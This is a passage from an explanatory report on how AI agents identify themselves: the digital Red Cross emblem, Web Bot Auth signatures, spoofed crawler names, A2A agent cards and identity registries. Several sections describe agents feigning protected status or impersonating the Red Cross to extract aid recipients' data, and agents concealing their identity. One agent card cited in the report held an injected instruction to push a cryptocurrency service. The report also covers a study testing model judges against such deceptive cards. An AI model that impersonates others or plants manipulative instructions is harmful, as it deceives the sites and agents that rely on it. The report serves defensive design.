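The emblem cannot technically stop an attacker. D'Cunha and Vignati say that it is not a cybersecurity tool, just as the physical emblems are not shields. According to *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection*, the ICRC argues mainly that it would prevent attacks on humanitarian systems by mistake. How much it would help therefore depends on how many attacks are mistakes, and there is little public evidence about that.

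Stéphane Duguin runs Protect.ngo, a foundation that helps humanitarian groups with cybersecurity. He told Swissinfo that these groups are threatened mainly by criminals, who attack anyone who might pay, and by states, which target organisations whose work or beneficiaries they oppose. These states would learn nothing new from the emblem. Duguin still calls it a good solution for targeted attacks in conflicts because it confronts attackers with their legal obligations, though he also recommends other protective measures. He warns that nobody knows yet what the emblem will cost, and that some organisations may be unable to afford it.

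Linker told ETH Zurich that hackers had occasionally avoided humanitarian targets, for ethical reasons or to avoid attention, and that colleagues in Bonn planned to interview hackers about whether they would respect an emblem. The 2023 forum heard that activists on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine had pledged to scale back their operations. Such pledges are weak evidence that attackers would spare a valuable target because it carried an emblem. Gisel said the ICRC was "counting on" better protection but that time would tell.

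Automation could make it easier for willing attackers to respect the emblem. ETH Zurich notes that most cyberattacks are now automated, which is why ADEM's emblems are machine-readable. Attack software could check for an emblem when it first surveys a network, before doing any damage. An army could build this check into an AI agent and have it run every time, without relying on an operator to remember, but it could also choose to leave the check out.

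### An AI agent that feigns protection

The emblem marks computers and networks. It does not show what an agent running on them is doing or whose instructions it follows, so how much it helps against an agent that feigns protected status depends on the agent's method.

Suppose a military AI agent runs on an army's server and shows a hospital's emblem to avoid a counterattack. ADEM lets the other side detect this by checking the emblem, because the address in it doesn't match the server and the army can't change it without the hospital's key. But if the army's own government endorses a false emblem for the server, every signature will be valid. The other side would then have to distrust that government or find out what the server does, and ADEM would help mainly by preserving evidence.

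An agent might instead write to a relief organisation's warehouse, claim to work for the Red Cross and ask for the names of people receiving aid. It could attach a genuine emblem from a Red Cross server. The emblem would not prove who sent the request, because the server gives it to everyone, but an employee or another AI agent might see the valid signature and believe the request. This is the same mistake as treating a correct company name as a sign of honesty. Even if the sender controls the marked server, the emblem shows only that others must not attack the server, not that the sender is entitled to anyone's records.

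The hardest case is an agent that really does run on a hospital's server, because an intruder installed it there or hijacked the hospital's own agent. The emblem remains valid while the agent attacks other systems. A defender who trusted the emblem completely would let the attack continue, but striking back at the server might cut off patient records. The defender can still block the incoming traffic and contact the hospital, since respecting a protected server doesn't require accepting its traffic.

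## Web Bot Auth: AI agents that sign their web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that lets an AI agent's software sign each request it sends to a website. The Red Cross emblem can't include a fresh signature, because military hackers must be able to check it without alerting the server's owner, but an agent that visits a website makes contact anyway. OpenAI already uses Web Bot Auth for one of its agents, and Google is testing it. Most web requests are still unsigned, however, and some companies would prefer that websites not recognise their agents.

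### How websites recognise bots now

A bot is a program that visits websites automatically. Some bots are crawlers, which collect pages for a search index or for training AI models, and others are AI agents doing a task for someone. Requests normally include a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Anthropic's training crawler, for example, uses the name ClaudeBot. Site owners put these names in firewall rules and in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each bot may read.

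The name a program sends with a web request offers no security, because any program can send any name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, adds that an agent may have an honest reason to call itself Chrome, since some pages display properly only in a browser they recognise.

A site can also check the IP address a request came from. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use. A forger can't easily fake an address, because the site sends its reply there. Some operators also support reverse lookups. The site asks the DNS which name belongs to the address, then looks up that name to confirm it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can give it any name.

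Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* describes how the consultant Duane Forrester used both methods on a new website. Twenty requests were labeled as coming from CCBot, which collects pages for an archive that many AI developers train on. None came from CCBot's published addresses. Four of the addresses had names belonging to someone else. The other sixteen had no name, which was inconclusive, but Forrester traced them to cheap rented servers. He concluded that all twenty requests were fake.

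Address lists are also hard to maintain. Meunier and Major note that several companies may have a claim to the same cloud address, and that buying a dedicated block is slow and expensive. Sites have to keep their copies of the lists current. In August 2026 Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in one update, according to PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026). Lists don't help with agents that run on a user's own computer, because their requests come from the user's address.

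### How often bots give a false name

Several companies have checked the names that bots give against published IP addresses. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers two weeks of traffic to its customers' sites, and DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) covers January and February 2026. Both companies sell bot protection.

| Source | Requests examined | Share with a false name |
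|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security, July 2025 | All requests under 16 AI crawler names | 5.7% |
| HUMAN Security, July 2025 | ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT | 16.5% |
| DataDome, February 2026 | PerplexityBot | Nearly 2.4% |
| Search Engine Journal, two weeks | 33 requests under AI assistants' names | 81.8% |
| Search Engine Journal, two weeks | 799 requests under Googlebot's name | 86.6% |

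The shares differ so much partly because they depend on the number of genuine visits. Forrester's site was new and got only six genuine visits from AI assistants, so 27 false ones made up most of the total. With 1,000 genuine visits, the same 27 would have been 2.6%.

PerplexityBot had the highest rate in DataDome's data, so the rate for ChatGPT-User must have been lower than 2.4%, compared with 16.5% in HUMAN Security's data seven months earlier. The two companies have different customers and may not count in the same way, so the difference doesn't show that impersonation has declined. DataDome still recorded 7.9 million requests that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User and 16.4 million that falsely claimed to come from Meta's training crawler.

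Some bots use false names to copy content. HUMAN Security found one luxury property listing that such bots had copied more than 54,000 times from a single site. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* (2026) describes scanners that used six AI crawler names between 28 July and 23 August 2026 while requesting files that often contain passwords and cloud access keys. They worked from 824 addresses, none of them on the companies' published lists. Their ClaudeBot string matched the real one exactly, but they never requested robots.txt, the file that Anthropic's real crawler requested most. One of the six names, Google-Extended, is a word that site owners put in robots.txt to opt out of AI training. No crawler uses it as a name, so all 263,849 sessions that did were forged. GreyNoise did not see whether any site returned a file.

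DataDome also sent requests that falsely used an AI assistant's name to 698,214 popular websites. PPC Land reports that 79.7% of the sites did not block or challenge the requests. Many of those sites may let anyone read their public pages, in which case the false name made no difference. The danger is greater at sites that give known bots special treatment, such as exempting them from request limits.

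### Signing and checking a request

To use Web Bot Auth, an operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on its website. No certificate authority has to approve the key. The operator's software then signs each request with the private key and includes the directory's location.

Willison came across an early example in August 2025, when ChatGPT's agent visited a page that displayed the request it had received. Willison published the signature's settings:

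| Item | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | https://chatgpt.com | Shows where the keys are |
| Signed parts | The site's name, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent line | Ties the signature to this request |
| Created | 4 August 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | Starts the period of validity |
| Expires | 21:53:58 the same day | Limits reuse |
| Key identifier | A hash beginning "otMqcjr1" | Selects the right key from the directory |
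| Nonce | A long random string | Lets the site detect a repeated request |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature's purpose |

(The method is the type of request, such as fetching a page or submitting a form. The path is the part of a web address after the site's name.)

Under the draft's rules, signing and checking a request like this one works as follows:

1. The agent's software writes out the signed parts and the settings as a few lines of text. It signs the text with OpenAI's private key and adds the signature to the request.
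2. The website reads the Signature-Agent line. If it has no stored keys for chatgpt.com, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection.
3. The website looks for a key with the identifier in the request. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a copy of OpenAI's directory containing that key, which was valid until 8 August 2025.
4. The website writes out the same lines of text from the request it received, and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
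5. It checks that the signature hasn't expired. If it keeps a record of nonces, it also checks that this one is new.
6. It decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

An impostor who writes "https://chatgpt.com" in the request still can't produce a signature that matches a key in OpenAI's directory. The website must also record which directory each key came from. If it stored all keys together without their sources, an impostor could publish a key on their own site, sign a request with it and name chatgpt.com, and the website would attribute the request to OpenAI.

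A successful check shows that someone with a key published at chatgpt.com signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a lookalike address, publish a key there and sign valid requests, just as they can get a valid certificate for a lookalike website.

The scheme also depends on ordinary website certificates, because only the encrypted connection assures a website that the directory came from chatgpt.com. An attacker with a false certificate for chatgpt.com, like the one DigiNotar's servers signed for Google, could send the website a false directory if they could also intercept the website's traffic.

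### What the signature leaves out

The draft requires an agent to sign only the name of the site it is visiting and its own Signature-Agent line, leaving the method, path and content of the request unsigned by default. It recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours.

Suppose a shopping agent signs only these required parts when it reads a shop's returns policy. Anyone who copied the signature could attach it to any other request to the same shop until it expired, and the shop would attribute that request to the agent's operator. The copy would not work at a different shop because the signature includes the shop's name. Encryption stops eavesdroppers from copying the signature, but the signature may still appear in a log or pass through another company's server before reaching the shop.

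OpenAI's request was much safer, because its signature also covered the method and path and lasted only an hour. But a signed path doesn't include anything after a question mark in the address, where many sites put search terms or quantities. An agent can protect those by signing the full address, or by signing each one separately, which still works if a server along the way rearranges the address. To protect the content of a form, it must also sign a hash of the content. Meunier and Major did not require this because most bots only fetch pages, and the software would have to compute the hash before sending each upload.

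The nonce is optional too, and it works only if the website stores each nonce it receives until the signature expires. A large site has to share that record among all its servers, or a copied request could succeed at a server that hadn't received the original. To save work, a site can check one signature and then give the agent a token for the rest of its visit. Anyone who copies that token can use it, just as the thieves used Drift's tokens.

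The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key directly. Instead, the operator removes the key from its directory, and websites stop accepting it when they next refresh their copies. In the draft's example, websites may keep a copy for a day. If they refresh at random times, a stolen key would keep working for 12 hours on average after removal, and for up to 24 hours at some sites. Meunier and Major say that only short signature lifetimes act faster. Short lifetimes limit how long a copied signature can be used, but a thief who has the key can keep making new signatures.

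### A card that describes the agent

A valid signature might come from an operator the website has never heard of. In June 2026 Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, proposed that each operator publish a card describing its bot. The card can include:

- the bot's name, a contact address and a link to its public keys
- the name it looks for in robots.txt, and which of the file's instructions it follows
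- whether a user's request sets it off or it crawls by itself
- what it does with the data it collects
- how many requests it expects to send, such as an average of ten a second and a maximum of 100

A registry would be a list of links to these cards. Anyone could run one, even as a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, and websites would choose which registries to use. A registry could also notify websites when it added or removed an entry, so they might learn about a bad operator before their next scheduled update.

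The operator writes the card's contents, nearly all of which are optional. A signature on the card would show that nobody else had changed it, but an operator could still promise to obey robots.txt and then ignore it. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious parties may register properties that aren't theirs, and they tell software to verify any signatures present, but they do not require registries to investigate the operators they list. The card would be more useful for holding an operator to its stated purpose and request rate, since a website could compare these with what the bot did.

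### Which operators sign

The operators' own documents describe a system in early use:

| Operator | What it signs | How websites recognise its other bots |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | Its search crawler has a published name and address list |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment | Names, address lists and reverse lookups |
| Amazon | Requests from AgentCore Browser, which its customers use to run agents, if they switch signing on | Its crawlers have published names and address lists |
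| Anthropic | No signing mentioned for its three crawlers | Names and an address list |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that the browser signs every request. At launch the browser could not log in to websites or make payments, which limited the damage a hijacker could do. Signatures can identify an agent even when its user-agent string does not. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that OpenAI's earlier agent, which also signed its requests, could present itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. OpenAI still recommends that site owners recognise its search crawler by its name and address.

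Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep checking IP addresses, because Google doesn't sign every request and is still studying the protocol's effects. It also suggests that a website that needs to respond quickly can answer first and check the signature afterwards, then penalise later requests if the check fails. That would be reasonable for serving a public page, but not for accepting an order that the site can't cancel.

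Most site owners will leave the checking to the company that delivers their pages or filters their traffic. OpenAI lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel as checking its signatures automatically. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does so in its firewall. The firewall's rule for AI bots used to block those it couldn't verify, and AWS (2025) announced that the rule would now let bots with valid signatures through by default.

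Meunier and Major say that a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature and has no grounds for treating the request differently. This is true of web traffic as a whole, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. But when a sender claims to be a particular agent, a missing signature can be strong evidence that it isn't. If OpenAI signs every request from its Cloud browser, an unsigned request in that browser's name is almost certainly false, unless a server along the way removed the signature. An unsigned request in Google-Agent's name could easily be genuine, because Google signs only some of that agent's requests. The calculation for telephone calls therefore applies to each operator separately, and an operator that signs every request can protect its own name without waiting for others to do the same.

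### Agents that do not identify themselves

Some bots use a well-known bot's name to get better treatment, while others avoid recognisable names. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced pages from the researchers' own websites into chatbots' answers and found that some AI systems had fetched them under generic names. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. According to Cloudflare's count, reported by PPC Land, Perplexity sent 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day, as well as 20 to 25 million under its own name.

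Websites may also struggle to detect undeclared agents by other means. DataDome warns that AI tools operating a full browser are harder than ordinary crawlers to distinguish from human visitors.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, which has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon from within the user's account. Amazon alleged that the assistant did so without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of the site's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered a temporary ban on Perplexity's access. The judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that its customers' permission did not change this.

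The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the ban and then overturned it on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court held that the user, rather than the AI tool, "accesses" the website under the law. According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The court concluded that the assistant could not operate wholly independently, because it relied on the user and on those servers.

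The decision concerned only the temporary ban, so it did not settle the lawsuit. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for AI agents or for liability under other laws. A dispute over a website's terms, for example, could turn out differently. But the lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) expect the ruling to influence how other retailers respond to agents.

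Whether Comet's assistant was impersonating anyone depends on who counts as the site's visitor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that users operate the tool and that Perplexity itself does not access Amazon. By that reasoning, an ordinary browser's name is fairly accurate. The site's owner may still want to know whether a person or a program is choosing the products. Digital Content Next, a publishers' group, filed a brief in the case, and PPC Land lists major publishers among Amazon's supporters.

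Web Bot Auth can't settle this argument, because an agent's maker can choose not to use it. Meunier and Major designed it for "honest clients that want to be recognised". A maker who expects a site to turn its agent away has little reason to have the agent sign, and the signature would make the agent easier to block. Site owners who want agents to identify themselves have to offer something in return, such as fewer tests meant to screen out bots.

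### Could a few companies become gatekeepers?

The protocol has no central issuer, and any operator can publish a key. However, a few network companies check traffic for many websites, and their default settings could determine which sites an agent can reach. Since 15 September 2026, websites new to Cloudflare have blocked agents and AI training bots by default on pages with advertising, according to Cloudflare (2026). Owners can change the setting, but many will probably leave it alone.

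A valid signature is also not enough to put an agent on Cloudflare's list of signed agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* says that an agent must generally act for individual users and must comply with the company's policy. Such lists make it easier for site owners to allow an agent. OpenAI's instructions tell owners who use Akamai, Cloudflare or HUMAN Security to select an existing entry for OpenAI's agent and allow it. A small operator without an entry would have to persuade each company to add one or each site owner to write a special rule.

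The companies involved have other interests too. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and employees of Cloudflare and Amazon wrote the registry proposal. Amazon sells a browser that signs agents' requests, and it also went to court to keep another company's agent out of its online shop.

The main reply is that the draft lets any website check signatures itself, without a prior arrangement or a fee to a network company. Competing registries could also stop one company's list from becoming the only one websites rely on. But an unfamiliar agent still needs a good reputation, and the draft deliberately leaves open how it should earn one.

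Signing may be easier than the alternatives for small operators, since publishing a key costs much less than buying a block of IP addresses. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, complains in *Showing up on the web with agent identity* that sites now treat all automated visitors alike for safety. The operator must still protect the key, sign every request and replace the key regularly. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025), AWS offers to do this for customers and to spare them from registering with several firewall companies. This makes signing simple but leaves the customer dependent on Amazon.

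Small websites have a similar choice. A site that checks signatures itself has to fetch files from addresses chosen by strangers. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size of those files and the time spent waiting for them, and blocking addresses inside the site's own network. An owner who doesn't want to maintain all this will probably pay a network company to check the signatures.

### Anonymity and blind signatures

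Signed requests also make an agent easier to track, because two websites that compare their records can see that the same operator visited both. This reveals little about a customer of a service with a million users, since all the users' requests carry the service's name. But someone who runs a personal agent and publishes its key on their own domain would be identifiable at every site the agent visited, which gives people another reason to use a large operator's agent. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals, and say that anyone who doesn't want their agent identified should not use the protocol.

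Anonymous credentials, which are status markers that don't reveal the holder's identity, could help with this. Meunier and Major leave them outside their draft, but the IETF published a related standard, Privacy Pass, in 2024. An issuer that knows the agent's operator gives the agent single-use tokens. The agent gives one to a website, which can check that the issuer signed it but can't tell which agent received it. Even if the website and the issuer compared records, they couldn't use the token to link the visit to the agent.

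This is possible because the issuer signs each token without seeing it. The earlier RSA example shows how. The public key consisted of 33 and 3, the private key was 7, and the signature on the fingerprint 4 was 16. Suppose the agent wants a signature on a token with that same fingerprint:

1. The agent chooses a secret number, 2, and raises it to the 3rd power to get 8. It multiplies 8 by the fingerprint, 4, and sends the result, 32, to the issuer.
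2. The issuer raises 32 to the 7th power and divides by 33. The remainder happens to be 32 again, and the issuer sends it back.
3. The agent divides 32 by its secret number and gets 16.

The agent now has a valid signature on the fingerprint 4, but the issuer has seen only the number 32. With a real key and a large random secret, the issuer can learn nothing about the token from the number it sees.

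A website could use such tokens to limit traffic. If the issuer gave each operator 1,000 tokens a day, no operator could send more than 1,000 requests a day to sites that required one per request. The websites would have to record which tokens agents had already used, and operators could sell their spare ones. A website also couldn't tell the issuer which agent had misbehaved, at least with this simple version. The issuer would itself become a gatekeeper, because it would decide who received tokens.

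Anonymous tokens can show that a visitor is within its limits, but not which company it comes from. So a website that gives OpenAI's agent special access would still need OpenAI's signature.

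## Signed agent cards: how agents identify themselves to each other

Web Bot Auth helps a website recognise an agent that visits it. An agent that hands work to another company's agent needs to know who runs that agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for such handovers, addresses this with agent cards, files that describe what an agent does and how to reach it. An operator can sign its agent's card, but the signature doesn't show that the description is true.

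Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard. Huawei, for example, uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside apps.

### What a card contains

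Suppose the hospital's booking agent has to send its order to an agent at the pharmacy. It first gets the pharmacy's card, either from a fixed location on the pharmacy's website or from a catalogue. An administrator can also supply the card.

Version 1.0 defines 14 fields for a card, eight of which are required (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, *We Have All the Cards*, 2026). The required fields include the agent's name, a description, a list of skills and the endpoints, which are the addresses that accept tasks. The operator's name, the accepted login methods and the signature are optional, so a card can meet the standard without revealing who runs the agent.

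The description and skills are free text. The hospital's agent feeds them to its AI model, which decides whether to use the pharmacy's agent, often without human review.

### How signing a card works

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the procedure:

1. The operator's software sets aside the signature field and certain empty fields. It writes the rest in a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces. Without this step, two copies of the same card could have different hashes just because of their spacing.
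2. It writes a header with the signature algorithm and the key's identifier. The header can also include a web address where clients can get the public key.
3. It signs the header and the card together and adds the signature to the card.
4. The client, here the hospital's agent, puts the card it received into the same standard form. It gets the public key from the address in the header or from its own list of trusted keys, and checks the signature.

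If someone copies the pharmacy's card and changes only the endpoint to redirect orders, the signature check fails. But an impostor can still sign a new card in the pharmacy's name and list their own website as the source of the public key, so the hospital's software must separately verify that the key belongs to the pharmacy.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* calls signed cards a form of "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare (2026) is more careful, writing in *A2A v1.0*, a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, that signing protects a card against alteration but doesn't establish identity, and that the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Otsuka and colleagues also describe A2A's signatures as providing only integrity.

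When the hospital's agent fetches the card directly from the pharmacy's website, the site's ordinary certificate already shows where the card came from. A signature is more useful when the card arrives through a catalogue, or when an intruder has replaced the card on the pharmacy's site. Against an intruder, it helps only if the hospital's agent requires a signature and the intruder can't also replace the public key. In Ghumare's sample code, the key file is on the same site as the agent.

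Neither the card's 14 fields nor the header fields in the specification include an expiry date. If the pharmacy gave up an endpoint and someone else took it over, an old copy of the card would still pass verification, and clients using it would send orders there until they stopped accepting the key.

A signed agent card identifies only the agent that receives a request. The agent that sends the request has to authenticate separately, using a login method listed on the receiving agent's card, such as a bearer token. If a pharmacy's card doesn't require a login, an impostor can send it an order in a hospital's name, even if both organisations have signed their cards.

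### How many cards are signed

There appears to be no public count of how many live cards are signed. Pico (2026) claimed in *Your Agent Card is Naked*, a May post on the website of the company AgentLair, that every card in production was unsigned, but gave no survey to support this. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million domains and found only 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains, but did not report how many of them were signed.

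While adding a section for agent cards to a directory of APIs, Lane concluded that most published cards are not A2A cards (*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, 2026). Even a complete count of public cards would leave out agents that companies use only internally or share privately with partners.

Signing was still optional in November 2026, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that it protects only agents that choose to sign. Checking signatures is optional too. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, describes signing and checking as separate settings that developers have to switch on, so an operator can sign its cards without any client checking them.

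### Correctly signed cards that deceive

A fraudster can register a domain, publish a card there and sign it with their own key. Every statement about who published the card may be true, as it was in Carroll's certificate for the second "Stripe, Inc". The card can still exaggerate what the agent does, or contain text meant to sway the AI model that reads it.

In a study of this kind of deception by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, two people independently labelled the 310 cards from the probe and agreed on 300 of them. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 cards as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency service, and its description included an instruction to make that service the top recommendation. The labels concern only the cards' text, since nobody tested whether the agents did what their cards promised.

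Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose SECCARD, a set of defensive checks that an agent runs before it acts on a card. The first check confirms that the card has the required fields. Fixed rules then look for warning signs such as disguised characters, and a separate AI model, the "judge", reads the text and rates it harmless, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so a manipulative card can't make it take any action, though the card might still mislead it into giving a harmless rating.

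They tested nine models as the judge, without combining the models' ratings with the fixed rules. Besides the 310 real cards, they used 600 altered cards and 260 deceptive cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch. They made the altered cards by adding each of ten kinds of deception to 60 harmless real cards. In the table, "suspect" covers both suspicious and malicious cards.

| Judge | Real suspect cards caught (of 28) | Real harmless cards flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Invented cards caught (of 260) |
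|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 42.7% |
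| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

The last two columns use a stricter standard. A card designed to be malicious counted as caught only if the judge rated it malicious, not just suspicious.

GPT-5.5 did best overall. It caught 25 of the 28 real suspect cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. If deception were rarer, say one card in 1,000, the same error rates would produce about nine correct warnings and 500 false ones for every 10,000 cards. An operator could have staff review the flagged cards, but that would remove much of the benefit of letting agents find each other automatically.

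The headline result was that 97.0% of altered cards were caught, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This looks better partly because the false-alarm rate comes from only 60 harmless cards, of which GPT-5.5 flagged one. The 5.0% false-alarm rate from 282 cards is a safer guide. The tests also didn't measure whether the deceptive cards would have fooled a working agent, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt their cards over time to future research.

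### Who should vouch for an agent

A judge can look for suspicious text, but it can't tell from the text who runs an agent or whether the agent has the skills it claims. Someone else has to check those things and sign the result. A2A currently relies mainly on the operator's web domain. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central registry. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifiers that operators create themselves, backed by credentials from several issuers.

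| | Web domain | Central registry (InterSAGE) | Decentralised identifiers (AgentDID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Who controls a web address | The developer, code, operator and setting | Whatever each issuer has tested, such as the model or tools |
| Who can mis-issue | Any certificate authority that the client trusts | The registry, or a thief with its root key | Any issuer that the verifier trusts |
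| What happens when a key is lost | The operator publishes a new key on its site | The registry revokes the old card and signs a new one | A separate admin key authorises a replacement |
| Status | In use, with optional signatures | A design | A prototype on a test network |
| Measured cost | No published figures for A2A | None yet | $0.88 and 15.37 seconds to register, about 6.5 seconds to authenticate |

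### Relying on the web domain

A key on the pharmacy's website shows that someone who controls the site put it there. This helps a hospital that already knows the pharmacy's web address, but as with Web Bot Auth, an impostor with a lookalike address or a false website certificate may still pass the check.

Replacing a lost key is simple because the domain stays the same. A card can carry two signatures during the change, so clients that know only the old key can still check it. If a thief has the old key, clients also have to stop accepting it. Under the specification, clients must not use revoked keys, but its signing rules don't specify how clients would learn that a key has been revoked. Losing the domain is worse, since its next owner could publish their own card and key there.

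*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) suggests strengthening this approach with logs modelled on Certificate Transparency. Each card would include the agent's public key and an identifier computed from that key, the domain and the time. The logs would record the agent's actions and changes to its identity, and might help the pharmacy discover a key it never created.

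### A central registry

In InterSAGE, a Global Agent Registry signs an identity card for each agent. Before signing, it checks that the developer is enrolled, checks the agent's code against a recorded hash and confirms the operator's identity through a login such as Google's. It also records where the operator will run the agent. The signed card contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the maximum permissions it can ever have.

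InterSAGE also covers agents' claims about their skills. A skill's developer signs a credential that names the agent holding it, so another agent can't present a copy as its own. The client can check that the skill comes from that developer and needs no permissions beyond the agent's limit. This is better evidence than a free-text description, but the developer could still have exaggerated what the skill does.

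The identity card defined by Zou and colleagues has only one signature, the registry's, so a thief with the registry's root key could sign a card for any agent. Zou and colleagues argue that a forger would need the developer's key, matching code, the operator's login and the right setting all at once, but that is true only of someone applying to an honest registry. Several registries could share the work, though a client that trusted all of them would be exposed to the weakest, as browsers are with certificate authorities.

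The registry makes it easier to recover from a stolen key by revoking the old card, signing a new one for the same identity and ending active sessions. When it revokes a card, it also cancels the cards of all agents whose authority came from that card. This cuts off agents working for the thief, but it could also stop many legitimate agents in the middle of their work.

InterSAGE is only a design so far, and Zou and colleagues have left performance tests for later papers. Simpler catalogues are already in use. Google Cloud's *Register and manage A2A agents* explains how an administrator can make an agent available to a company's staff by entering the details of its card. Ghumare notes that there is no standard registry that agents from different companies could all consult.

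### Decentralised identifiers

A decentralised identifier is a name that anyone can generate, linked to a document that lists the holder's public keys. AgentDID records these identifiers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, so no single company can take one away. But an impostor can create an identifier as easily as the pharmacy can, so the identifier doesn't show who holds it.

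Issuers provide that evidence. One might confirm who created the agent, and another might test its tools or certify that it meets data protection rules. An issuer can check which model the agent uses by sending the agent a new prompt and looking for a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model's text. This works only for models whose text is watermarked.

When two agents meet, the verifier sends a random number, and the other agent returns its credentials with a signature over that number to prevent replay. The verifier gets the public key from the blockchain, checks the credentials, and confirms that it trusts their issuers. It can also set a small task to test whether the agent is working. Passing shows that the agent can do the task now but doesn't guarantee that it will behave honestly later.

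A careless issuer can mislead only those who trust it. The same is true of the authorities behind the Red Cross emblem. Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has a negligible chance of forging an identity, but the proof assumes that issuers do their job correctly, so it doesn't cover wrongly issued identities.

Each agent has an operational key for everyday signing and an admin key for changing its records. If someone steals the operational key, the operator can use the admin key to replace it. Xu and colleagues describe no remedy for a lost admin key. Because there is no central registry to appeal to, the operator would probably have to create a new identifier and ask every issuer for new credentials.

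The prototype ran on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Xu and colleagues estimated that registration would cost $0.88 per agent, based on average Ethereum prices over the year to November 2025, so the cost would vary with those prices. Registering 1,000 agents would cost $880, which might discourage mass registration but not a fraudster who needs one convincing agent. The estimate excludes the issuers' tests of models and skills, which could easily cost more than registration.

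The whole exchange, including the test task, took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once. That delay is acceptable for a large order, but an agent that checked 20 unfamiliar suppliers one after another would need about four and a half minutes.

AgentDID doesn't entirely replace the other two approaches, because its issuers connect an agent with a real organisation by consulting a trusted registry or looking for the organisation's identifier on a website whose ownership they can verify. AgentDID's credentials may be most useful as status markers, such as a regulator's confirmation that an agent belongs to a licensed pharmacy. The hospital's software could require that confirmation even if it had already identified the pharmacy by its web domain.

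## Payment mandates and delegation: proving whom an agent acts for

A shop that receives an order from someone's shopping agent needs to know which company runs the agent, whose money it is spending, and how much that person has agreed to spend. Delegation tokens and payment mandates are signed markers that record the person and the spending limit. Google and Visa have each launched a system for purchases by agents. Google's can stop an agent from paying more than its user allowed, but neither system can stop a hijacked agent from making a bad purchase within the limit.

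### An agent with its user's login

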